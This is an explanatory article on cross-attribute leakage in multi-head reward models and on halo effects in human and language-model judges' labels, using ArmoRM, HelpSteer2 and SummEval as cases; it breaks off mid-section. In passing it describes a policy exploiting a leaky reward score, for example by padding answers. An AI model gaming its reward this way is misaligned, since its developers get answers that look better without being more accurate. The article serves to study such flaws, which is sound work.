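# Cross-attribute leakage and halo effects in multi-head reward models

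## How multi-head reward models work and what counts as leakage

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people, or another model, would rate an AI system's output. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for adjusting a large language model after its initial training on text. Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every answer the language model writes during RLHF, so developers fit a reward model to a limited set of judgments and use it to score the rest. The language model being trained, called the policy, then shifts towards answers that earn higher scores. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy can drift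 into gibberish that happens to score well. A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy, as in best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Most reward models output a single score, but a multi-head reward model uses one shared network to compute separate scores for qualities such as correctness, coherence, verbosity and safety. A developer who sees that an answer owes most of its total score to its length can reduce the weight on length. This only works if each score measures the quality it is named after. Cross-attribute leakage occurs when a score also responds to a different quality, such as when smoother prose raises an answer's accuracy score even though its facts haven't changed. Training on that score would reward a policy for smoother prose even when its answers are no more accurate.

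### The two training targets

The more common target is a pairwise preference. An annotator compares two responses to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen response y_c beats the rejected response y_r:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

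Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

L_BT = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding any function of the prompt to every score leaves it unchanged, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. The loss also doesn't account for why the annotator preferred a response. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses will reduce it, including length if longer answers tend to be chosen.

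The other target is a set of ratings. Annotators mark each response on K attributes, and the model minimises the squared distance between its K scores and the K marks ℓ_k:

L_reg = Σ_k ( r_k(x, y) − ℓ_k )²

Ratings hold more information than preferences. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of two pairs of responses, one rated 1 and 5, the other rated 2 and 3. Converting the ratings into preferences gives both pairs the same label.

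HelpSteer2, a public rating dataset from NVIDIA, has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a model which has to predict verbosity explicitly can tell it apart from overall quality. That is a good reason to want separate heads, but a network can learn to score verbosity very well and still use the same features to score correctness.

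### Heads on a shared backbone

The shared network, or backbone, is usually a language model without its final word-predicting layer. It turns the prompt and response into a hidden state f(x, y), a list of d numbers taken at the last token (4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model). Each head is a list of d weights, w_k, and its score is the dot product of the two lists:

r_k = w_k · f(x, y)

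Some versions add a constant to the score. If an edit to the response changes the hidden state by Δf, each head k's score changes by w_k · Δf. An edit that improves only fluency therefore leaves the accuracy score unchanged if and only if the accuracy head's weights are orthogonal to Δf, which neither training loss requires.

Developers usually need a single number to rank responses or train a policy, so they combine the heads' scores. The simplest way is a fixed weighted sum. For their 70-billion-parameter model, Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the best weights for RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses, and settled on 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The weights can also depend on the prompt x, giving R = Σ_k g_k(x) r_k, where r_k is the score from head k and a small extra network called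 a gate outputs the weights g_k. The gate can then put most of the weight on safety for a request that could elicit something dangerous, and put it elsewhere for a maths problem.

### ArmoRM as a worked case

The best-known gated design is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024. It has 19 heads, called objectives in the paper, trained on labels from eight datasets. Five heads come from HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset of rated code. One covers safety, and the other three are overall quality scores from different collections. About 200 people in the United States labelled HelpSteer, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The team rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and kept near-duplicates, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, as separate heads because different judges had applied different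 rubrics. No response has all 19 labels, so the loss skips the missing ones.

The paper writes its regression loss as a minimisation over both the backbone and the heads, but the ArmoRM team froze the backbone when fitting the released model. That backbone came from a Llama-3 8B reward model that several of the same researchers had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in an earlier project. The team ran the data through it once, saved the hidden states, and fitted the last linear layer on a CPU with a standard linear regression routine.

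ArmoRM's heads use features that an earlier model learned for predicting overall preference, and training on the attribute labels didn't change those features. If distinguishing a true sentence from an equally well-written false one did little to help predict preference, the difference may be faint in the hidden state, and no correctness head can restore it. But because the backbone is frozen, the squared-error fit splits into 19 separate regressions, so the verbosity labels cannot alter the correctness weights. In a model like the HelpSteer2 one, the backbone trains along with the heads, so errors on every attribute change the same shared layers.

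The gate was trained last, on pairwise preferences, with everything else frozen. It takes only the prompt as input and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one. Because the response is not part of the input, a more fluent response cannot change the weights.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, against 83.6 for the preference model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter model. It has since fallen well behind. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM averages 62.3 over five newer benchmarks, against 76.9 for the single-score Skywork-Reward-V2. The preference model that supplied the backbone averages 64.3 on the same tests, so ArmoRM's 19 heads and gate no longer improve accuracy there. Researchers still study ArmoRM because its weights are public and each head scores a named attribute.

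### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Single-score reward models are still the default. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry training as the most popular choice and multi-attribute regression as less explored. Even NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer data did much to popularise attribute heads, trained single-score Bradley–Terry models and generative models for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives a score, so it needs no numerical head.

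Multi-head models have carried on alongside these, often in specialised fields, and their builders make different choices about what to share:

- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one preference head and several attribute heads together, and let both losses update the backbone.
- *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, freezes the backbone but gives each objective a small Transformer of its own as a head, fed with the hidden states of the last 50 tokens. It then adds up the scores.
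- *ReWorld* (2026) puts four heads on a model that judges video for robotics and combines them with fixed weights. An extra Bradley–Terry loss on the total brings the heads onto a common scale.
- Wang, He and colleagues reuse ArmoRM's data and a frozen preference-trained backbone, but replace the linear heads with a diffusion model that generates all 19 scores jointly. Their average rises to 66.2.
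- *LexReward* (2026), for Chinese legal text, trains a separate reward model for each dimension from one pretrained base, then merges them by arithmetic on their weights.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) directly compares head designs for helpfulness and harmlessness in a model that handles images and text. A policy trained on the single-head reward scored far below its starting point. A sequential design, which trains the attribute heads first and a combining head afterwards, brought only marginal gains, and the parallel design did better. Separate heads can therefore supply a better training signal, but better policy scores don't show whether each head measured only its own attribute.

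Zhang and colleagues present the coupling between heads as a benefit. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average attribute score is at least some constant times the preference score, minus an error term. One assumption is that the attribute ratings go along with overall preference, and the error term may be large enough to make the bound loose. Still, the theorem matters to anyone who wants independent scores, because it means a high overall score sets a lower limit on the average attribute score.

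### Leakage is an effect, not a correlation

A correlation between fluency and accuracy scores across many answers is not enough to show leakage. People and models that know a subject well often write about it clearly, so accurate answers may really be more fluent, and two heads without leakage would then give correlated scores.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity to measure instead. Take a response, change one attribute, hold everything else fixed, and record how far the reward moves. The average over many responses is the attribute's causal effect on the reward. Applied to one head at a time, the definition gives the leakage from attribute j into the score for attribute k:

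leakage from j to k = average of [ r_k(x, y with j present) − r_k(x, y with j absent) ]

The two versions of y must match in every respect except j. Reber and colleagues give the example of a test set whose negative texts also contain more typos. The difference in average reward between positive and negative texts then includes the penalty for typos, so it can suggest a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment.

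HelpSteer2's annotation guidelines contain a nearly ideal pair. The prompt asks, yes or no, whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. One response is "No", and the other is a full sentence with the same content. Both score 4 out of 4 for correctness, but "No" scores 0 for verbosity and the full sentence scores 2. The match is not perfect, because the full sentence also scores one point higher for complexity. A correctness head should give the two responses the same score, so any difference between its scores is leakage.

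What counts as leakage also depends on how the rubric defines each attribute. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness is a rating of overall quality, and correctness includes completeness. Fixing a factual error should therefore raise the helpfulness score, and adding a missing step can properly raise both the correctness and verbosity scores. In the HelpSteer2 labels, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.943 with correctness and 0.498 with coherence. Neither correlation is evidence of a fault by itself. Some of each may come from a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the separate scores, but the correlations alone don't measure how much.

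*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) expresses the same idea as a causal graph. It separates the features of a response that should determine the reward from those that should not, such as length or style, and requires the reward to stay constant when only features of the second kind change. A multi-head model needs a separate division for each head, because a feature like fluency should determine the fluency score but not affect the accuracy score.

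### Where leakage comes from

Leakage can come from the labels, from the backbone, or from the heads and the way a developer combines them.

**The labels.** Suppose raters let good prose sway them, so that their accuracy marks follow this rule:

accuracy label = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.3 × fluency

An answer with a true accuracy of 3 and a fluency of 1 gets an accuracy label of 2.7, while an answer with a true accuracy of 2 and a fluency of 4 gets 2.8, so the less accurate answer gets the higher label. A head that fits these labels perfectly reproduces the mistake, and a policy trained on it gains as much reward from one extra point of fluency as from 0.375 extra points of true accuracy. Giving the head its own backbone does not help, because the mistake is in the labels. Held-out labels from the same raters will not expose the problem either, because the head has zero error on them.

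If accuracy and fluency vary independently and by the same amount, the leaky score would still correlate at about 0.94 with true accuracy, and at 0.35 with fluency. But a perfectly clean accuracy score would also correlate at 0.35 with fluency in a dataset where the two qualities themselves correlate at 0.35. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to change fluency while holding accuracy fixed, which moves the leaky score by 0.3 per point of fluency and leaves the clean score unchanged.

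**The backbone.** Leakage can arise here even if the labels are flawless. If improving the facts and improving the prose move the hidden state in the same direction, no choice of weights can make a score depend on one but not the other. If the directions only partly overlap, separating them is harder but still possible. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity inside ArmoRM and found cosines between 0.341 and 0.954, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. That overlap is a reason to test the model but does not establish leakage, since Nadaf also found that the parts of the network contributing most to a score were often not the parts whose replacement changed it most.

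**The heads.** Even with honest labels and separate features, the fit itself can go wrong. Suppose the labels equal the true content quality C, but the backbone represents C only with noise of variance s², while it represents length exactly. Let content and length each have variance 1 and correlate at ρ. Least squares then gives length the weight

w_length = ρ s² / (1 + s² − ρ²)

This weight is zero only if the noise or the correlation is zero. With both s² and ρ at 0.5, length gets a weight of 0.2 and content 0.6, although length played no part in the labels. Length gets weight because it helps predict content, which is measured with noise. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind in which length had no true effect on preference but still received a weight of about 0.53. A policy could collect that reward by padding its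 answers. In real models, factual accuracy is likely to be affected in this way because it is hard to represent reliably, while length and formatting are easy.

Combining the heads' scores can cause leakage or add to its effects. A loss on the combined score, like the one in *ReWorld*, trains every head on the same overall preference signal, so a head can absorb part of a preference that belongs to another attribute. Corrections after training can also link the scores. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of its verbosity score from its other scores, so each of them depends on how good the verbosity head is. A plain sum counts leaked credit twice. If the accuracy head from the example above is added to a clean fluency head with equal weight, the total is 0.8 × accuracy + 1.3 × fluency. A developer who meant to value the two equally would have given fluency over 60% more weight than accuracy.

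## Halo effects in human raters and in the preference data they produce

A head that fits distorted labels perfectly will reproduce the distortion, so the labels are the first thing to check. Many labels come from people, whose ratings are prone to the halo effect. Psychologists were debating how to detect this effect decades before reward models existed.

### The early experiments

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920 after studying army officers' ratings of their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 manual, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. That judge's intelligence ratings had correlations of 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. For three other raters, physique had average correlations of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations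 were too high and too even. Intelligence plausibly makes cadets better leaders, but there is much less reason for it to correlate almost as strongly with physique. He described the raters as "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities", as quoted in CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition*.

Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets' intelligence or character, so his case rested on what seemed plausible. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argue that correlations between ratings cannot show that the effect exists. The qualities may really go together, as accuracy and fluency may. Raters' tastes can also produce a correlation. A football player may admire brawn and a hearty manner, while a drama student admires lean looks and wit. If brawny people tend to be hearty and lean people witty, each rater's marks for looks and likability will correlate, even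 though neither judgment has influenced the other.

Nisbett and Wilson varied only an instructor's manner. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. Half the students saw him being warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students, while the other half saw him being cold and distrustful. All of them then rated on 8-point scales how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

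The warm version scored 5.48 for liking and the cold version 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found the speaker's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, compared with very few of the cold group. The differences on all three attributes were statistically significant, with t values between 3.78 and 4.71.

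The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm part, which would have made him actually better looking in that version. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The silent tapes couldn't test whether his accent was lighter in the warm version, so the accent result is less secure than the results for appearance and mannerisms.

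The students did not notice that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them, most denied it. Another 56 were asked whether their opinions of his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version believed these traits had made them like him less. Most students stuck to their denials when questioned afterwards, some heatedly. A developer therefore learns little by asking annotators whether they kept their ratings separate.

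Whether a finding about accents applies to factual accuracy depends on what the rater knows. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo, where people fill in qualities they know little about from their general impression, from a strong one, where that impression changes their judgment of something they can observe directly. Earlier studies in which people guessed at personality from attractive photographs could show only the weak kind. An annotator who doesn't look up a claim in an AI system's answer also has to guess its accuracy from everything else. An annotator who does look it up has firmer evidence than a student deciding whether an accent is irritating, so the strong halo may matter less. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, by Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, reviews the same tendency in consumers' ratings, which also cover brands and other objects.

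### True and illusory halo

A correlation between ratings of two qualities can include true halo, which exists because the qualities really go together, and illusory halo, which the rater adds. William Cooper used these terms in his 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*. Separating the two requires knowing the true correlation between the qualities, which researchers seldom did. They also disagreed on how to calculate halo. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on rating errors and found inconsistent definitions, measures and methods.

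*Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* describes an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes either immediately or after a delay. The researchers knew the true correlation for each set and varied it widely between sets. The correlations between ratings rose and fell with the true ones, but only slightly, and it took extreme differences between the sets to produce a reliable change. Raters overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small.

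Suppose raters' scores for two qualities correlate at about 0.5 whether the true correlation is 0.2 or 0.7. The raters have added 0.3 in the first case and removed 0.2 in the second, but the observed correlation alone can't distinguish the two. In reward-model data, illusory halo is therefore most likely between largely unrelated qualities, such as an answer's polish and its accuracy.

In their 1993 review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt found the major elements of the traditional view wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo is common, inflates correlations and does harm. Since nobody had managed to separate true from illusory halo, they proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

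The criticism of the indices also applies to reward models, because a developer who finds a high correlation between accuracy and clarity labels has the same problem. The doubt about harm applies less well. If the separate marks are hard to tell apart, a manager who only wants to know which employee is best overall may lose little, but the harm is greater for a developer who trains a policy on the separate scores.

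### Three ways to measure halo

The easiest measure of halo is the raw correlation between a rater's marks for two qualities. The second measure, residual halo, is the correlation that remains after accounting for the true level of each quality. To calculate it, a researcher obtains verified scores for each quality, regresses the rater's marks on those scores, and correlates the residuals. The third method is an experiment that changes one quality while holding the others constant.

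Four invented answers, scored from 1 to 5, are enough to compare these measures. In each cell, accuracy comes before clarity.

| Answer | Verified scores | Tone | Marks from a rater swayed by tone | Marks from a rater who mixes the two qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | friendly | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| B | 2, 4 | brusque | 1, 3 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| C | 4, 2 | brusque | 3, 1 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| D | 4, 4 | friendly | 5, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

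The verified scores for accuracy and clarity are uncorrelated. The rater swayed by tone adds a point to both marks for a friendly answer and subtracts a point from both for a brusque one, which gives the marks a raw correlation of 0.5. Subtracting the verified scores from the marks leaves residuals of +1 and +1 for the friendly answers and −1 and −1 for the brusque ones. The residual correlation is therefore 1, and all of the halo is illusory. If the verified scores had equalled this rater's marks, the raw correlation would still be 0.5, but the residuals would all be zero and all of the halo would be true. It is therefore impossible to tell from the marks alone whether the halo is true or illusory.

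The other rater ignores tone but lets each quality spill into the other:

accuracy mark = accuracy + ½ × (clarity − 3)

clarity mark = clarity + ½ × (accuracy − 3)

The raw correlation is now 0.8, but the residual correlation is zero. This is because the residuals in the accuracy marks depend only on clarity, those in the clarity marks depend only on accuracy, and the two qualities are unrelated in these four answers. Residual halo detects an outside influence that pushes both marks the same way, but it can completely miss direct leakage between them. To find that leakage, the researcher has to fit the accuracy marks to both verified scores at once. The developer needs to know the resulting weight on clarity, which is 0.5 here.

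Both calculations depend on the verified scores. If those scores came from experts whose ratings had a halo effect, the calculations treat that halo as real correlation between the qualities. If the scores are merely noisy, some of the real quality remains in the residuals, so qualities that are really correlated will seem to show illusory halo.

An experiment avoids this problem. Suppose an editor rewrites answer C to raise its clarity from 2 to 4 without changing its facts or tone. The rater who mixes clarity with accuracy will raise the accuracy mark from 3.5 to 4.5. Since the facts are the same, the extra point is an error, whatever the answer's true accuracy. Reber and colleagues define leakage in a reward model the same way.

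### What the HelpSteer correlations can and cannot show

NVIDIA's two rating datasets provide only raw correlations. For HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 37,120 responses, all written by one 43-billion-parameter model and each rated by one annotator. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used responses from several language models and a small share from human writers, and at least three annotators rated each response. The last column below gives the agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators after filtering, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

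| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The overlap between the rubric's definitions of helpfulness and correctness could explain much of the 0.94 correlation between them without any halo effect. Wang and colleagues note that nearly all the HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, so differences in helpfulness came mainly from factual quality. Using several annotators also removes some random error, which alone would raise the correlation above HelpSteer's 0.85.

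A halo effect could produce the same figure. The same annotator rates a response on all five attributes, and the guidelines list helpfulness first. An annotator who has just decided that an answer is very helpful may be reluctant to call it incorrect.

The agreement figures help a little here. Helpfulness has an agreement of 0.79, the same as correctness. If an annotator's errors on one had nothing to do with their errors on the other, the correlation between averages of three annotators could not exceed about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality:

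(3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

The observed 0.94 is slightly higher. The gap is weak evidence because it is small and kappa only approximates reliability, but it suggests that an annotator who is too generous on helpfulness is usually too generous on correctness as well. A halo effect would produce this pattern, and so would an annotator who noticed an error the others missed and rightly lowered both scores.

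The original HelpSteer raises a similar question about coherence. Its four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, but correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add almost nothing. For coherence to correlate with helpfulness at 0.63 and still add so little, it must correlate with correctness at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. That is high, because the paper defines correctness as including the facts without errors and coherence as expressing them clearly and consistently. Hard prompts may have made the model's responses both wrong and muddled, or the single annotator may have let one fault affect both ratings, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

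The lower correlations in HelpSteer2 don't prove that its annotators had less halo. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4 there, which leaves less variation to correlate with other attributes. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness, from 0.26 to 0.06, as a sign that long answers influenced annotators less. That may be right, but the average response also grew from 497 to 1,493 characters. Short answers in the first dataset may often have left out something useful, so longer answers would have been more helpful there, but length would matter less once most answers were long enough. The correlation can also be near zero despite a halo, if annotators' liking for length offsets the harm done by padding.

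### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested annotators by changing the responses. Crowd workers marked whether each news summary, product description or how-to guide contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or irrelevance. A different group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5.

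As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Answering the wrong prompt does not make a response's statements less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts in absolute terms. The halo effect appeared in factuality and self-contradiction, which take more effort to judge, but not in repetition or formatting, so annotators weren't simply marking bad responses down on every criterion.

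In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or hesitantly, and in complex or simple language. Annotators reviewed 1,500 responses, and a separate group confirmed that the style had changed as intended. Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it says, so the researchers estimated the true error rates by carefully checking 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

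Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response was assertive. They disagreed most clearly with the researchers about hesitant responses. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in these than in ordinary responses, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language barely changed crowd workers' estimates of factual errors, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the complex responses.

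This is better evidence of illusory halo than any of the HelpSteer correlations, but it has weaknesses. The researchers who supplied the reference judgments knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their judgments are not strictly unbiased. The models wrote new responses for each style, so the facts were not identical between versions, and the comparison depends on the reference judgments being right. The hesitant style also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main results and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions.

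When Hosking and colleagues fitted the overall quality scores to the error marks, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt had much smaller weights. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. A developer who collects only an overall judgment, or only a choice between two responses, cannot tell why the two are correlated. Some annotators may like a confident style, which a reward model could legitimately learn. Others may choose the confident answer because its confidence has convinced them that it is true. The dataset records the same choice in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry loss treats them identically. With attribute labels, a developer can at least compare the accuracy marks with the facts.

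### Crowd and expert raters on the same summaries

SummEval is a public benchmark of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote from 100 articles. Five crowd workers and three people with a background in summarisation research rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the summary is true to the article), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps what is important).

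Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared the two groups by treating each pair of criteria as two people rating the same summaries. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the crowd's four criteria, alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across pairs, with a mean of 0.45. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the crowd came close to scoring a single quality four times.

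The experts' mean was only 0.05 because positive and negative values largely offset each other. Their ratings of coherence and relevance agreed at 0.52, and their ratings of consistency and fluency at 0.43. The other four pairs were slightly negative, between −0.20 and −0.15. The mean of the absolute values is 0.27, so the experts did link some criteria strongly while keeping others separate.

The contrast comes partly from how the groups used the scale. Alpha falls when one criterion gets consistently higher marks than another, even if the two rise and fall together. The experts' median mark for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, which lowers its agreement with any criterion they marked more harshly. The crowd's most common mark was 4 for all four criteria, which raises agreement between them. Ordinary correlations would be a fairer test of halo. Haldar and colleagues note that the benchmark's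 creators found the crowd's scores highly correlated across criteria.

The crowd's ratings also matched the experts' poorly. Agreement between the two groups' median ratings was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance, −0.35 on consistency and −0.39 on fluency. Agreement between each expert and the median of the other two averaged 0.42 to 0.75, depending on the criterion. Scale use probably explains some of the negative figures too, but a developer who trained a consistency head on the crowd's labels would be training it to measure something quite different from what the experts meant by consistency.

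The crowd workers' agreement with each other would not have made any of this obvious. Their agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in the first round. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. Raters who share a halo will agree with one another, so high agreement does not prove that the attributes are separate. The second round also makes it impossible to tell how much of the experts' advantage came from expertise and how much from extra work.

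### Ways to collect labels with less halo

The 1926 personnel manual already recommended that judges rate everyone on one ability before moving on to the next, instead of rating one person on every ability before moving on to the next person. The manual says this lessens the halo but doesn't give figures for the reduction. The reasoning is sound, since a judge who has just rated 50 people's leadership has a less vivid impression of any one of them when rating their intelligence.

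Rating each attribute in a separate reading would make annotation much more expensive. HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 responses, with an average of 3.41 annotators each, so annotators read responses roughly 73,000 times. A separate reading for each of the five attributes would raise that to about 364,000. The cost would rise less than fivefold, because marking verbosity would take less time than checking facts. Collection is already wasteful, as NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of the HelpSteer2 annotations during quality control.

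If one group marks only accuracy and another marks only clarity, one person's mood or general opinion of a response cannot affect both marks. This takes about as much reading as separate passes but requires more recruits. Separating only accuracy from the style attributes takes less reading, though still twice as much as marking all the attributes together.

Using separate groups of raters for each attribute does not remove a halo that the response itself triggers. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive writing misled the people who marked factual errors, even though they were not asked to rate assertiveness or overall quality. If a friendly opening sways everyone, it will raise the accuracy scores in one group and the clarity scores in the other.

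Developers with several annotators per response can check for halo effects specific to individual annotators without collecting more data. They can correlate each annotator's accuracy mark with the same annotator's clarity mark, then with a different annotator's clarity mark for the same response. If the first correlation is much higher, individual impressions are linking the marks. But as with HelpSteer2, some of the difference may come from one annotator spotting a real fault that the others missed. A small difference does not rule out a halo effect, because one shared by all the annotators will appear in both correlations.

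Requiring annotators to check facts against sources may reduce halo effects, because an annotator who has looked up a claim has less need to guess from its tone whether it is true. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Hosking and colleagues' own careful checks found errors that crowd workers had missed, but their experiment did not compare crowd workers who had to check sources with crowd workers who did not. In SummEval, crowd workers had to judge whether each summary was consistent with its article, and their marks still disagreed with the experts'. Providing a source may achieve little unless annotators also have to identify the passage that supports or contradicts each claim.

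Such checking is slow and needs people who know the subject. NVIDIA removed prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a quicker, partial measure, a box where annotators record that they are unsure because they could not verify the key information. A developer could leave correctness labels marked this way out of training, or give them less weight. That would help when annotators know they are unsure, but the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were confident and mistaken about what had influenced them.

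Fully checking only a few hundred responses is more practical and can provide verified accuracy scores. Regressing the ordinary accuracy labels on both verified accuracy and clarity estimates how much clarity has leaked into the ordinary labels.

A developer can also edit some responses to change only their tone or polish, mix both versions into the ordinary annotation tasks, and have different annotators score each version. Any consistent difference between the accuracy scores is halo. If the difference between paired scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point, around 90 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 points. This costs far less than relabelling a dataset, and it measures leakage in the labels on the same scale as leakage in the heads. Most of the work is writing edits that don't change the facts, since making a hesitant sentence assertive can turn a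 cautious claim into a false one.

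## Checking attribute labels written by language-model judges

GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback labels behind five of ArmoRM's 19 heads. Developers often use such LLM judges (language models prompted to rate outputs against written criteria) because they cost far less than human annotators. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that judges' verdicts on single criteria now also serve directly as training rewards. Either way, a judge that gives polished prose higher scores for accuracy passes that fault on to the model it helps train.

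One judge often labels a whole dataset, so its errors don't cancel out as those of several annotators might. Adding more judges may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the same criteria to three current low-cost LLM judges and to Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text. On a sample of HelpSteer2 responses, the four had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human labels. The human labels contain errors too, and the annotators worked from different instructions, but agreement between judges is still poor evidence that their labels are right.

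Language-model judges are much easier to test than people. A developer can submit the same answer hundreds of times, changing one sentence or rewording one criterion, in fresh calls that don't include the earlier versions.

### Early findings on anchoring and confused criteria

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score SummEval's news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, including what it has already written, so the coherence score can influence the consistency score that follows. Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring, after people's tendency to stay close to the first number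 they see.

A single impression of the summary could have set both scores, so the correlation alone doesn't prove anchoring. A second experiment tested the effect of order. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored coherence first, its coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.391 when coherence came second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. That drop is too small for anchoring to be the main reason the scores were so similar. Stureborg and colleagues still recommended asking for only one attribute per reply.

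They also removed the news article from the prompt, which left GPT-3.5-Turbo with nothing to check the summary against. Its consistency scores still correlated with the experts' at 0.167, two-thirds of the original 0.250. Some of that correlation may come from the model's own knowledge of the news. The rest must come from other features of the summary, much as people fill in what they can't observe in Nisbett and Wilson's weak version of the halo effect.

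*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model judges on deliberately damaged texts. GPT-4 damaged each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and table descriptions in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality. Human annotators checked a sample to establish which of 11 criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on one criterion at a time.

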